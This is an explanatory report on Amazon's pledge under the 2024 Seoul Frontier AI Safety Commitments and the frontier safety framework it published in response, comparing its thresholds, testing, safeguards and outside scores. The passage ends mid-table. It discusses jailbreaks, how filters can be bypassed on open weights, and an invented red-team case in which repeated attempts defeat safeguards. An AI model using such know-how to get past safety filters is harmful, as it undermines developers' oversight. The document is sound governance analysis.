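# Amazon's Signing of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the Framework It Published in Response

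## What Amazon promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of eight voluntary pledges on developing and releasing the most capable AI systems. By signing, Amazon promised to publish a document before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it would find and limit severe risks from its most advanced models and what level of risk it would not accept.

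The UK government's announcement, *New commitments to develop AI safely have been agreed with 16 AI tech companies*, lists the other signatories as eight more American companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai) had joined by 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025).

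In the same announcement, David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of global public policy, said the company was "proud to endorse" the commitments, which he called in many ways "the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms". He agreed that companies should be open about how they manage the risks of frontier models and how they are "honoring their global commitments", but he did not mention thresholds or the promise to stop.

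The signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that can do many kinds of task and whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An earlier official definition had read "today's most advanced models". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that dropping "today's" makes the frontier move as models improve. It also means that a company whose best model trails the leaders could argue, on a strict reading, that it has no frontier model and therefore no obligations under the commitments until it catches up.

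A safety framework is a company's published account of how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about any it finds. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a company first tried it in September 2023.

### Two earlier pledges

In July 2023, Amazon was one of seven companies that made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House, set out in the fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed to test their systems internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters), and make it easier for third parties to report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated content, report what their systems can and cannot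 do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The Seoul signatories reaffirmed nearly all of these commitments in their preamble. The 2023 commitments did not specify a point at which a company would stop developing or deploying a model.

Amazon has a middling record on its White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Amazon scored 66.7%, level with Meta and above the 16-company average of 53%. Companies got no credit where the researchers found no public evidence, so Amazon may have done more than its score shows. The researchers' larger criticism was that much of the wording was too vague to establish what would count as fulfilment, and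 that nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance.

The second pledge is closer to what Amazon later signed. Before the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to describe their policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling". *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists all nine. The government's accompanying guidance, which contains an early version of most of the Seoul text, explained responsible capability scaling as setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each, and being prepared to pause if those safeguards are missing.

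The government asked, among other things, under what conditions a company would consider it unsafe to keep developing or deploying a model. Amazon named no such conditions in its reply, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It wrote that measuring the capabilities of frontier models was "an evolving science". It said it compared its Titan models with a baseline, such as access to the internet alone, and had found no added safety risk. It also listed questions for the field to settle first, including what a "capability" is and how it relates to risk.

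*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, scored six companies against 42 recommended practices. It gave Amazon 58%, the fifth-highest score, but praised the physical security of its data centres. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares and Matthew Gray also ranked Amazon second from last, though they thought no company's policy was adequate and start from the view that work towards smarter-than-human AI should halt. Gray also credited Amazon on security. In May 2024, less than seven months after declining to name a stopping point, Amazon agreed to publish one.

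### The eight commitments

The companies undertake to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, in line with the eight commitments, and to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France. Publishing the framework is the only duty with a date. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) treats the summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, as the deadline. Amazon cites the commitments in the framework it published that month, so it almost certainly meant the framework as its response.

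The other commitments are continuing duties. A company can meet the deadline by publishing a framework and still fail the other commitments by ignoring it. Because the framework is written in advance, it can't show that anyone followed it.

Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, always before deployment and "as appropriate" before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse and, as appropriate, outside evaluations.

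Commitment II contains the thresholds. Each company sets out the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Four demands come with this:

- Trusted actors should have a say in defining the thresholds, including the company's home government (for Amazon, that of the United States) as appropriate.
- The company should explain how it decided on them.
- It should give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.
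- It must check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and monitor how close a model is to doing so.

The original text uses "should" for the first three of these and the stronger "will" for the last. Thresholds should also fit any relevant international agreements that the company's home government has joined.

The signatories left "severe" undefined. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own. The UK government indicated that these might cover AI that helps malicious actors acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or that evades human oversight. Companies did not have to adopt that list in their frameworks.

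Companies may also choose what kind of threshold to use. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a known weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company might require that the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage with the system not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already use risk thresholds. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks nearly as reliably, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A company that doesn't define risk thresholds can say what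 its model must not be able to do without saying how much danger it will accept. The Seoul text permits this, although it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed whichever kind of threshold the company chooses.

In Commitment III, companies agree to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, such as changing how a model behaves or securing unreleased weights, to keep risks within the thresholds.

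Commitment IV is the strongest of the eight. Companies set out the process they will follow when a model reaches a risk threshold, and they continue developing and deploying it only if they assess that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described this to The Independent as setting thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", but the commitment also covers development.

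The clause is hard to apply. The company sets the threshold, runs the assessment and judges the result. If the threshold is a capability, adding a filter or a monitoring system doesn't usually bring the model back below it, because the underlying model is still as capable as before. The company then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and the signatories agreed on no standard for that. The promise not to develop a model is also weakened because testing during training is required only "as appropriate". A company might not learn that a model has crossed a threshold until the model is finished, when there is little development left to stop.

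Under commitment V, companies keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four commitments, which includes checking whether safeguards still work and contributing to emerging standards. Under commitment VI, they adhere to commitments I to V and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources this takes. Commitment VII is to be publicly transparent about how they are implementing the first six. Under commitment VIII, they explain how outsiders (governments, academics, civil society and the public) take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it.

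### Room for manoeuvre

The opening sentence describes the commitments as "voluntary", and "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments, mostly in passages about outside involvement or early testing. Under commitment VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, so a company could apparently comply by stating that none are.

Commitment VII has the broadest exception. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company itself judges what is disproportionate. It should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate, but the public has no obvious way to tell whether it has.

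Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, but they must announce the change publicly and give reasons. This is sensible in a field that moves so fast, but it also lets a company weaken its framework without breaking its word, as long as it does so openly.

No body received power to enforce the pledges. They carry no legal weight, as AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* noted the following week. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the official announcement but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. For its report *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, and a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". The question had some basis, because Politico had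 reported that April that three of the four major developers that agreed at Bletchley to open their models to Britain's AI Safety Institute before release had not yet done so.

Under Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, California now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind. That obligation is separate from the Seoul commitments and gives nobody the power to enforce them.

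In practice, enforcing the Seoul promise falls to whoever reads the frameworks. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI said on the day that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies are doing enough. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published frameworks and found their promises often too vague for a reader to tell whether a company had kept them.

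### Questions to put to any signatory's framework

1. Did the company publish it by the Paris summit, and does it deal with severe risks?
2. Are the thresholds clear enough that two people with the same test results would agree on whether a model had crossed one?
3. Does the company say who outside it helped to set the thresholds and why it put them where it did, and does it give specific examples of intolerable situations?
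4. How will it notice that a model is getting close, and does it test before and during training or only before release?
5. Which safeguards follow when a model reaches a threshold, and what evidence would show that they are enough?
6. Does the company promise to stop if they are not enough? Does that promise cover development as well as deployment, and who makes the decision?
7. Who inside the company is responsible for all this, and with what resources?
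8. What part do outsiders play in checking the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it?
9. Has the company published enough about particular models for a reader to tell whether it followed its own process?
10. If it has changed the framework, did it announce the change and give its reasons?

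## How Amazon's framework decides whether a model may be released

The Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon's response to the Seoul commitments, has five pages on how the company tests and releases models and a three-page appendix on its existing security practices. METR gave Amazon feedback while the company was developing the document. The framework's central rule is that Amazon will not release a model to the public without "appropriate" safeguards if tests before deployment show that the model has reached one of three thresholds.

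### Which models and which risks

The rule applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon". The company doesn't define "frontier" here or set a threshold for model size or computing power. It has so far applied the framework to its Nova models. In its voluntary *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (October 2025), Amazon wrote that it uses the framework to classify the risks of these models. Its researchers have also published evaluations of two of them, in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026).

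The rule seems to apply to Ergo too, since Amazon developed it. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December as a "frontier open-weights model". The framework has no separate provisions for open weights, although some of its safeguards only work while a model runs on Amazon's own servers.

The framework does not cover other companies' models, even when Amazon sells access to them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, offers many of these models through its Bedrock service, including Anthropic's Claude. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, by AWS chief information security officer Amy Herzog, explains how AWS prepared to offer Claude Fable 5 again after a period when customers could not use it. The AWS red team worked with Anthropic to improve the model's protections, and when a request triggers them, another Claude model answers instead. Herzog judged that Fable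 would not give adversaries "significant new security capabilities". This standard is similar to Amazon's own cyber threshold, but Herzog does not cite the threshold or the framework.

The framework covers only severe risks that are unique to frontier models as they grow in size and capability, and that need specialised tests and safeguards. Amazon handles matters such as fairness and privacy in a broader responsible AI programme.

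### The three thresholds

Amazon calls its thresholds Critical Capability Thresholds. All three are capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds.

| Field | Who gains the ability | What the model makes possible | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | A person who is not an expert in the subject | To "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon, with "expert-level, interactive instruction" from the model | Other publicly available research or tools |
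| Offensive cyber operations | A "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of the field | To discover "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate their development and exploitation | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Automated AI research and development | Nobody in particular: the AI replaces human researchers | To automate all the work of researching, building and releasing new frontier models, where those models would be severely dangerous, for example by accelerating work on enhanced CBRN weapons and cyberattack methods | No baseline stated |

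To reach the threshold for weapons or cyberattacks, a model has to provide "material uplift". Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A chatbot that repeats a textbook account of nerve agents provides little or no uplift, because anyone can find the textbook. Amazon does not say how much uplift counts as material.

A model must also meet every condition in a threshold to reach it. On a plain reading, speeding up the work of trained weapons scientists doesn't put a model over the CBRN threshold, because that threshold concerns people without such expertise. Nor does helping a novice to make a pathogen but not to deploy it. A model that finds new vulnerabilities reaches the cyber threshold only if it also lets the user automate the steps that follow.

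The threshold for AI research is the hardest to reach. It requires full automation, so a model that did nine-tenths of the work of building its successor would remain below it. The successor must also be a model that "will pose severe risk". Amazon says it does not treat automated research as dangerous in itself because faster AI development could help solve global problems as well as produce more dangerous models.

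### Testing a model

Amazon commits to testing its frontier models continually, including during training and before deployment. It will retest a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully improve the model's underlying capabilities.

The process starts with a maximal capability evaluation, which is meant to measure the most the model can do in the three fields. A model that refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) may still be able to write one, so a refusal at this stage is little evidence that the model lacks the capability.

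Amazon names three evaluation methods, including automated benchmarks and red teaming. Automated benchmarks are sets of tasks that software scores instead of a person, which makes candidate models easy to compare. Amazon uses public benchmarks and private ones it builds with experts. For red teaming, it relies on its own staff and outside vendors, and brings in specialised firms and academics when the subject requires it. When testing Nova Premier, it used Nemesys Insights to assess CBRN weapons risks and METR to assess automated AI research.

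Uplift studies match the wording of the CBRN and cyber thresholds most closely, because they measure what people achieve. One group attempts a task with the model, and a comparison group attempts it with existing resources such as internet search. For more on these studies, Amazon refers readers to *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers.

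Amazon accepts that a single evaluation usually won't be enough to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. But it doesn't promise to use all three methods on every model, and according to its October 2025 disclosure, it chooses among them "as appropriate". It also doesn't explain what it would do if the methods disagreed, for example if the benchmark scores were alarming but the uplift study showed no uplift.

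Amazon reviews the evaluation results for every frontier model as part of its launch process. When a result exceeds a threshold, the team that ran the evaluation must also report it to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president over the team that developed the model.

### Safeguards

Once a model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safety measures to stop users of the deployed model from drawing out the dangerous capability. It also adds security measures to protect the model's weights and the safety measures themselves, because an attacker who got hold of them could remove the protections.

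The safety measures that Amazon lists are ones it already used in February 2025:

- It reviews training data and removes material that could lead to unsafe behaviour.
- It trains models on examples and human feedback so that they behave as intended.
- It filters what users type and what the model replies.
- It trains models to resist customers who try to undo the safety training by fine-tuning (training the model further on their own data).
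- It has procedures for responding to reported incidents, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's protections.

The filters sit outside the model. According to Amazon, when someone sends a prompt to one of the main Nova models, a filter checks the prompt, the model writes a reply, and a filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Anyone who downloads an open-weights model can run it without these filters.

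Most of the security measures are also existing practice. Amazon encrypts model data and the intermediate copies saved during training, keeps its computing clusters on isolated networks, and requires engineers to have the right permissions and a hardware security token to reach model systems. The appendix also lists background checks on employees, monitoring for insider threats, a second person's approval for every code change, controlled access to data centres, and mathematical proofs that critical security software works correctly. These measures mainly protect Amazon's cloud business as a whole, and the company had them whether or not any model came near a threshold.

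Amazon's promises for the future are less specific. It describes the practices in the appendix as a baseline for "more advanced security approaches" that it is designing for when models are expected to reach the thresholds, but it doesn't say what these approaches are. It also says that its threat teams are building better ways to track sophisticated attackers' attempts to get around the security of AI models. It promises to keep paying outside researchers who find flaws, share information about threats with other developers, and work with governments and experts to keep the thresholds up to date.

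### The decision to release

After adding the safeguards, Amazon runs a safeguards evaluation, testing the model again to determine whether they adequately reduce the risk. Amazon considers safeguards adequate if, for example, they prevent "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". If they are inadequate, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has found and added others.

The document is slightly inconsistent about which models go through this step. The safeguards section places it after a model reaches a threshold, while the governance section requires both kinds of evaluation for every frontier model before deployment.

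Senior leaders review the plan for reducing the risk, including how Amazon will measure whether the safeguards work, and must approve the safeguards before deployment. They then review the results of the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision" on the launch. Amazon names the recipients of the initial report but doesn't say which of them makes the final decision, or what happens if the Chief Security Officer objects and the senior vice president wants to release the model.

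All of this controls deployment. Nothing in the framework requires Amazon to stop training a model that has crossed a threshold.

Two further duties apply whether or not a model reaches a threshold. Amazon will publish "information about the frontier model evaluation for safety and security" with each frontier model launch, in documentation such as the model's service card (a public summary of what a model is for and how the company tested it). The company will revisit the framework at least once a year, and update it as necessary or when the technology changes significantly. A review does not have to lead to a new version, and Amazon's October 2025 disclosure still linked to the February text.

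### An invented example

Suppose Amazon has trained a new coding model and begins the maximal capability evaluation for cyberattacks. The model and figures are made up. The model completes 70% of the tasks on a private benchmark, up from its predecessor's 30%. An outside red team, working with a copy that Amazon has not trained to refuse, finds two previously unknown flaws in widely used server software. Amazon then recruits 40 people who studied offensive security at university and gives each a week to find a serious new flaw and automate an attack on it. Nine of the 20 who have the model succeed, compared with one of the 20 who have only internet search and standard tools.

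Most people would probably call that material uplift. If the result had been four against one, the evaluation team would have had to use its own judgment, because the framework sets no numerical threshold.

The choice of comparison group matters just as much. The threshold refers to uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", and Amazon doesn't specify whether another company's AI model counts as a tool. Suppose the comparison group had been allowed to use a rival's model and eight of them had succeeded. The new model would then add almost nothing, and the team could conclude it was below the threshold, even though its capabilities would be the same. This choice will matter more as the models already on sale improve.

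Suppose the team compares the model with internet search and standard tools and decides that the model has crossed the cyber threshold. The team reports this to the senior vice president, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. The developers propose to train the model to refuse requests for exploits, add filters that look for such requests, and reduce the number of staff who can access the weights. Senior leaders can approve this plan or ask for more. The framework doesn't tie any particular safeguard to the cyber threshold, so senior leaders have no minimum standard for judging the plan.

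In the safeguards evaluation, red teamers attack the protected model and get a working exploit in three attempts out of 100. The framework sets no acceptable failure rate, so senior leaders have to decide whether the safeguards have prevented "reliable elicitation". Someone who tries once will almost certainly fail. But if each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97^100). Amazon could answer that its monitoring would catch such a person long before the hundredth attempt, but that claim would need evidence about the monitoring.

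If the reviewers judge the safeguards inadequate, the model stays unreleased while the developers add more. If they judge them adequate, Amazon can launch it. The reviewers might also prefer to start with a few vetted customers. It is unclear whether they would need to finish the process first, because the overview bars Amazon from "publicly" deploying such a model without safeguards, while later passages use only the word "deploy".

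At launch, Amazon would have to publish something about the evaluation. The framework's wording would allow either the full results of the uplift study and the 3% failure rate, or a paragraph saying that Amazon had tested the model and applied appropriate safeguards.

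## How far the framework meets each commitment

Amazon almost certainly met the deadline, although it didn't date the document. The PDF's filename contains "2-7" and "2-9", which look like 7 and 9 February 2025, and the Paris summit opened on 10 February. Amazon may have presented the framework there, since Krishna and colleagues, writing for the company, later referred to "our commitments made at the 2025 Paris AI Safety Summit". Even if Amazon posted it during the summit, few people would call that late. By March, METR (2025) had included it in a comparison of company frameworks.

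Several other signatories had still published nothing long afterwards. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks that March and still twelve in December, out of twenty signatories. Stelling and colleagues list six that had not published as promised: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM and Samsung appear on neither list. xAI did not release its final version until August 2025. Amazon did better than these companies but no better than its closest peers, since the Frontier Model Forum reports that all six of its members, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, have a framework.

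Publishing a framework is a low bar, though. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the signing, complains that people pay "almost no attention" to what such documents say. The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' promises, read them after the Paris summit. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* says the group concluded that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The group found vague thresholds at every company and gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

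### The text against the eight commitments

The verdicts below concern only the wording of Amazon's framework, set against the commitments as AGORA reproduces them.

| Commitment | Met on paper? | What the framework contains | What is thin or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Mostly | Tests during training, before deployment and before major updates | Assessment before training; where and how people will use the model |
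| II. Set thresholds and monitor them | Partly | Three named thresholds and a duty to test for them | Reasons for the thresholds, specific examples, a measure of closeness, government input |
| III. Explain the safeguards | Mostly | Lists of safety and security measures | Any link between a particular safeguard and a particular threshold |
| IV. Set out what happens at a threshold | Partly | No deployment until safeguards are adequate | Any promise to stop development |
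| V. Keep investing | Mostly | Research funding, payments to people who find flaws, work with industry bodies | A set process for rechecking safeguards after launch |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Mostly | Named recipients of reports; approval by senior leaders | Who makes the final decision, and with what resources |
| VII. Be transparent | Promised | Some information about evaluations with each launch | Any minimum for what Amazon will publish |
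| VIII. Explain the part outsiders play | Partly | Outside red teams and academics; METR's feedback | Any outside check on adherence |

Amazon's framework covers the basic questions of what the company tests for, when it tests, what it does about a bad result and which executives hear about it. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for its go/no-go procedure, and no company scored higher.

They also gave it 0% for the frequency of its evaluations, while METR lists Amazon among the nine companies that address the subject. Both judgments are defensible, because Amazon promises to test "on an ongoing basis" but sets no interval. Naver promises to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. The Seoul text doesn't require an interval, so Amazon's promise is enough for commitment I.

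Commitment II has the most gaps. Amazon explains why weapons, cyberattacks and automated research are dangerous, but not why it put the thresholds where it did. For example, it doesn't explain why the weapons threshold covers people without expertise but not trained scientists. It also doesn't say why it has no threshold for mass manipulation or for losing control of an AI system. Amazon scored zero for explaining its exclusions, as did four other companies.

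Amazon's framework also gives no specific examples of intolerable situations. Meta's framework describes one in which an AI breaks into a fully patched corporate network, protected by multi-factor authentication, with no human help. The signatories agreed to provide examples as well as thresholds, so it would not be enough for Amazon to say that each of its thresholds already describes an intolerable situation. Meta's example is specific without explaining how to carry out an attack.

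The lack of a measure of how close a model is to a threshold is more serious, because here the Seoul text uses "will" rather than "should". Amazon sets a single threshold in each of its three fields, with no warning level below it. Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk in each field, so its staff can see a model moving up the levels. Amazon's launch reviewers would see a near miss in the test results and could choose to compare successive models, but the framework requires telling the Chief Security Officer only when a result exceeds the threshold.

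As for who helped to set the thresholds, Amazon names only one outside contributor, METR, which it thanks for feedback. At least one organisation with relevant expertise therefore commented before publication, but the acknowledgement does not show what METR recommended, whether Amazon took the advice, or whether METR thought the result adequate. The commitment also mentions home governments, and METR is a private nonprofit. Amazon promises to work with governments on future versions of the thresholds but names none that contributed to the current ones.

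The words "as appropriate" probably allow Amazon's silence here, and such silence is common. Eleven of the twelve companies scored zero for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to accept. However, xAI named the outside bodies involved in its analysis of biological and chemical weapons, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

A company needs no new science to explain a choice, give an example or name the people it consulted. On measuring risk, Amazon could fairly reply that the science was immature. In early 2025 nobody knew how to put a reliable number on the risk, and a company that invented one would have misled its readers. Stelling and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Amazon scored 16% for risk analysis and 21% for governance in their assessment, while a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point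 would score 39% and 75%. They suggest that methods for risk analysis may not exist yet, while methods for governance exist but companies haven't adopted them.

Governance includes outside checks on whether a company follows its framework. G42 commits to annual external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic, in the version of its policy that the study covered, commits to roughly annual third-party reviews. Amazon hires outsiders to test its models but assigns nobody outside the company to check whether it follows the framework. Under commitment VIII, Amazon could have stated in one sentence that there is no such outside check, but it didn't address the question.

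### "Deploy", not "develop or deploy"

Commitment IV covers development as well as deployment, but Amazon promises only to delay deployment until it has found adequate safeguards, which assumes that they can be found. During the delay, Amazon could train the model further or start on a stronger one.

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, including Amazon's. It found conditions for halting development in eight, including those of all five other members of the Frontier Model Forum, but not in Amazon's. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 25% for its policy on pausing, noting that it doesn't commit to putting development on hold. The two analyses agree about Amazon but disagree about some other companies. METR found conditions for halting development in Google DeepMind's framework but not in xAI's, while Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 10%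 and xAI 50%.

Commitment IV asks each company to set out a process, and Amazon has none for stopping development. Amazon could argue that it had no need to repeat the Seoul commitments because its framework cites them on the first page, but this is weak because a citation doesn't set out a process. A better argument is that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach. This works fairly well for weapons and cyberattacks, provided nobody steals the weights, but badly for automated research, because an AI that replaces researchers would do so inside the company, before any release.

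The omission of development has since become less unusual. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments from the third version of its policy and explained why at length. That doesn't change what Amazon signed, and Amazon's framework gives no reason for the omission.

### Use inside the company

Stelling and colleagues point out that Amazon's rule may not cover internal use, because Amazon switches between "publicly deployed" and "deploy". If it doesn't, Amazon could give a model over a threshold to its own engineers before completing the safeguards evaluation. The tests it promises "prior to deployment" might also come after months of internal use, although its promise to test during training makes that less likely.

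Amazon commits to adding security measures once it finds that a model has reached a threshold, and the framework doesn't limit this to models it plans to release. These measures should make a model harder to steal, but they would protect less against misuse by an employee with legitimate access, and very little against danger from the research the model is doing for Amazon. The Seoul commitments use the word "deploy" without "publicly", so a framework that excluded internal use would fall short of them. Amazon could clarify whether its framework covers internal use by defining "deploy".

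### A baseline that moves

Amazon measures uplift against public tools. If those tools include rival AI models, its weapons and cyber thresholds rise whenever a rival releases a better model.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with internet search alone, and that testers count a gain of ten percentage points as material. A company releases a model that raises the success rate to 10%, a competitor then releases one that raises it to 15%, and so on. After six releases the rate is 35%, seven times the starting rate, but each model has added only five points to what was already available. Every company could truthfully report that its model was below the threshold.

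Other companies have avoided this by fixing the baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which METR quotes, compares the model with "tools available in 2021". Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Amazon could easily have done the same. The only specific example of an existing tool in its framework is internet search, so its evaluators may well use a baseline without AI, but the wording doesn't require them to.

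There is a serious case for a moving baseline. If a dangerous capability is already freely available, holding back one more model that has it protects almost nobody. Stelling and colleagues also report an argument from the Frontier Model Forum that static thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Amazon is a member of the Forum, as are most of the companies that would benefit from a moving baseline. Critics answer that standards can fall across the industry when every company measures itself against the others.

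Flexibility is easier to justify in deciding whether to release a particular model than in defining a threshold. Under Commitment II, a company sets out what level of risk it would find intolerable, and a small addition to a large risk can leave the total intolerable. The Anthropic policy in the study was more open about this. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already created the danger without equivalent protections, but unlike Amazon, it promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

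Stelling and colleagues count the uplift wording in Amazon's favour because a trial can at least measure uplift. Yet they criticise relative standards at Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic without mentioning Amazon's.

### How high "fully automating" stands

Amazon's threshold for automated research has no moving baseline, but it requires full automation. OpenAI has a threshold based on speed, which is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

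If AI did nine-tenths of the work of building a new model almost instantly, and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, the work would go ten times as fast. That is twice the acceleration in OpenAI's threshold, but the AI model would still be below Amazon's threshold. The real speed-up would probably be smaller, because experiments also have to wait for computing power, but it seems clear enough that a model would reach OpenAI's threshold before Amazon's.

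Amazon could fairly argue that a high threshold is appropriate because the Seoul commitments call for the point at which risk becomes intolerable, not the first sign of trouble. But a high threshold makes it more important to measure how close a model is to reaching it, and the framework includes no such measure. A company whose only threshold is full automation could have very little time to respond once a model reached it.

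### The scores

The most detailed outside assessment is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% and weighted four areas equally in the total. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

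Amazon scored 18%, the median, and tied with Microsoft for sixth place behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere came last with 8%.

| Area | Amazon | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 11% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 16% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 23% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 21% | 20% | 75% |

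Amazon's best result was 74% for measures to protect model weights, far ahead of Microsoft's 49% in second place. Under the study's weighting, this contributes about three of Amazon's 18 points. Much of the score comes from a detailed appendix on security practices that Amazon's cloud business already had. Amazon scored zero for both board oversight and internal audit.

The study contains at least one mistake about Amazon. It faults the company for omitting nuclear and radiological risks, but both are in the name of Amazon's first threshold. Raising the score on that criterion from 25% to 50% would add just over one point to the total, so Amazon would still trail Google DeepMind. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. This doesn't affect Amazon's score, but it is a reason not to read much into the exact ranking.

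The researchers gave Amazon's framework 18% against a deliberately ambitious standard, so the score is not the share of its Seoul commitments that Amazon met. Many of their criteria, such as a board risk committee or whistleblower protections, go beyond anything the companies signed. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also checked only whether a framework includes a practice, not how good the practice is, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score the same passage differently.

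The researchers read only the frameworks, so the score does not measure what companies do in practice. Amazon may test its models more carefully than its framework requires. It could also do less than it promised, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results.

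## What Amazon has shown about applying the framework to its models

The best evidence of how Amazon applies its framework comes from two papers by its own researchers, one on Nova Premier and one on Nova 2.0 Lite. The researchers concluded that both models were safe to release, but published the papers weeks after the models became available to customers.

Amazon released the first Nova models in December 2024, two months before the framework, so it had no published thresholds to test them against. Amazon said it trained and tested them for qualities such as safety, fairness, accuracy and privacy. Nova Pro, one of these models, became the main point of comparison in both papers.

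The table combines the main benchmark scores that Krishna and colleagues reported for Premier in July 2025 and for Lite in January 2026.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous knowledge of biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP-Chem | Hazardous knowledge of chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Correcting an error in a laboratory procedure (multiple choice) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
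| BioLP-bench | Correcting such errors in open-ended answers | 10–11% | 23% | 24% |
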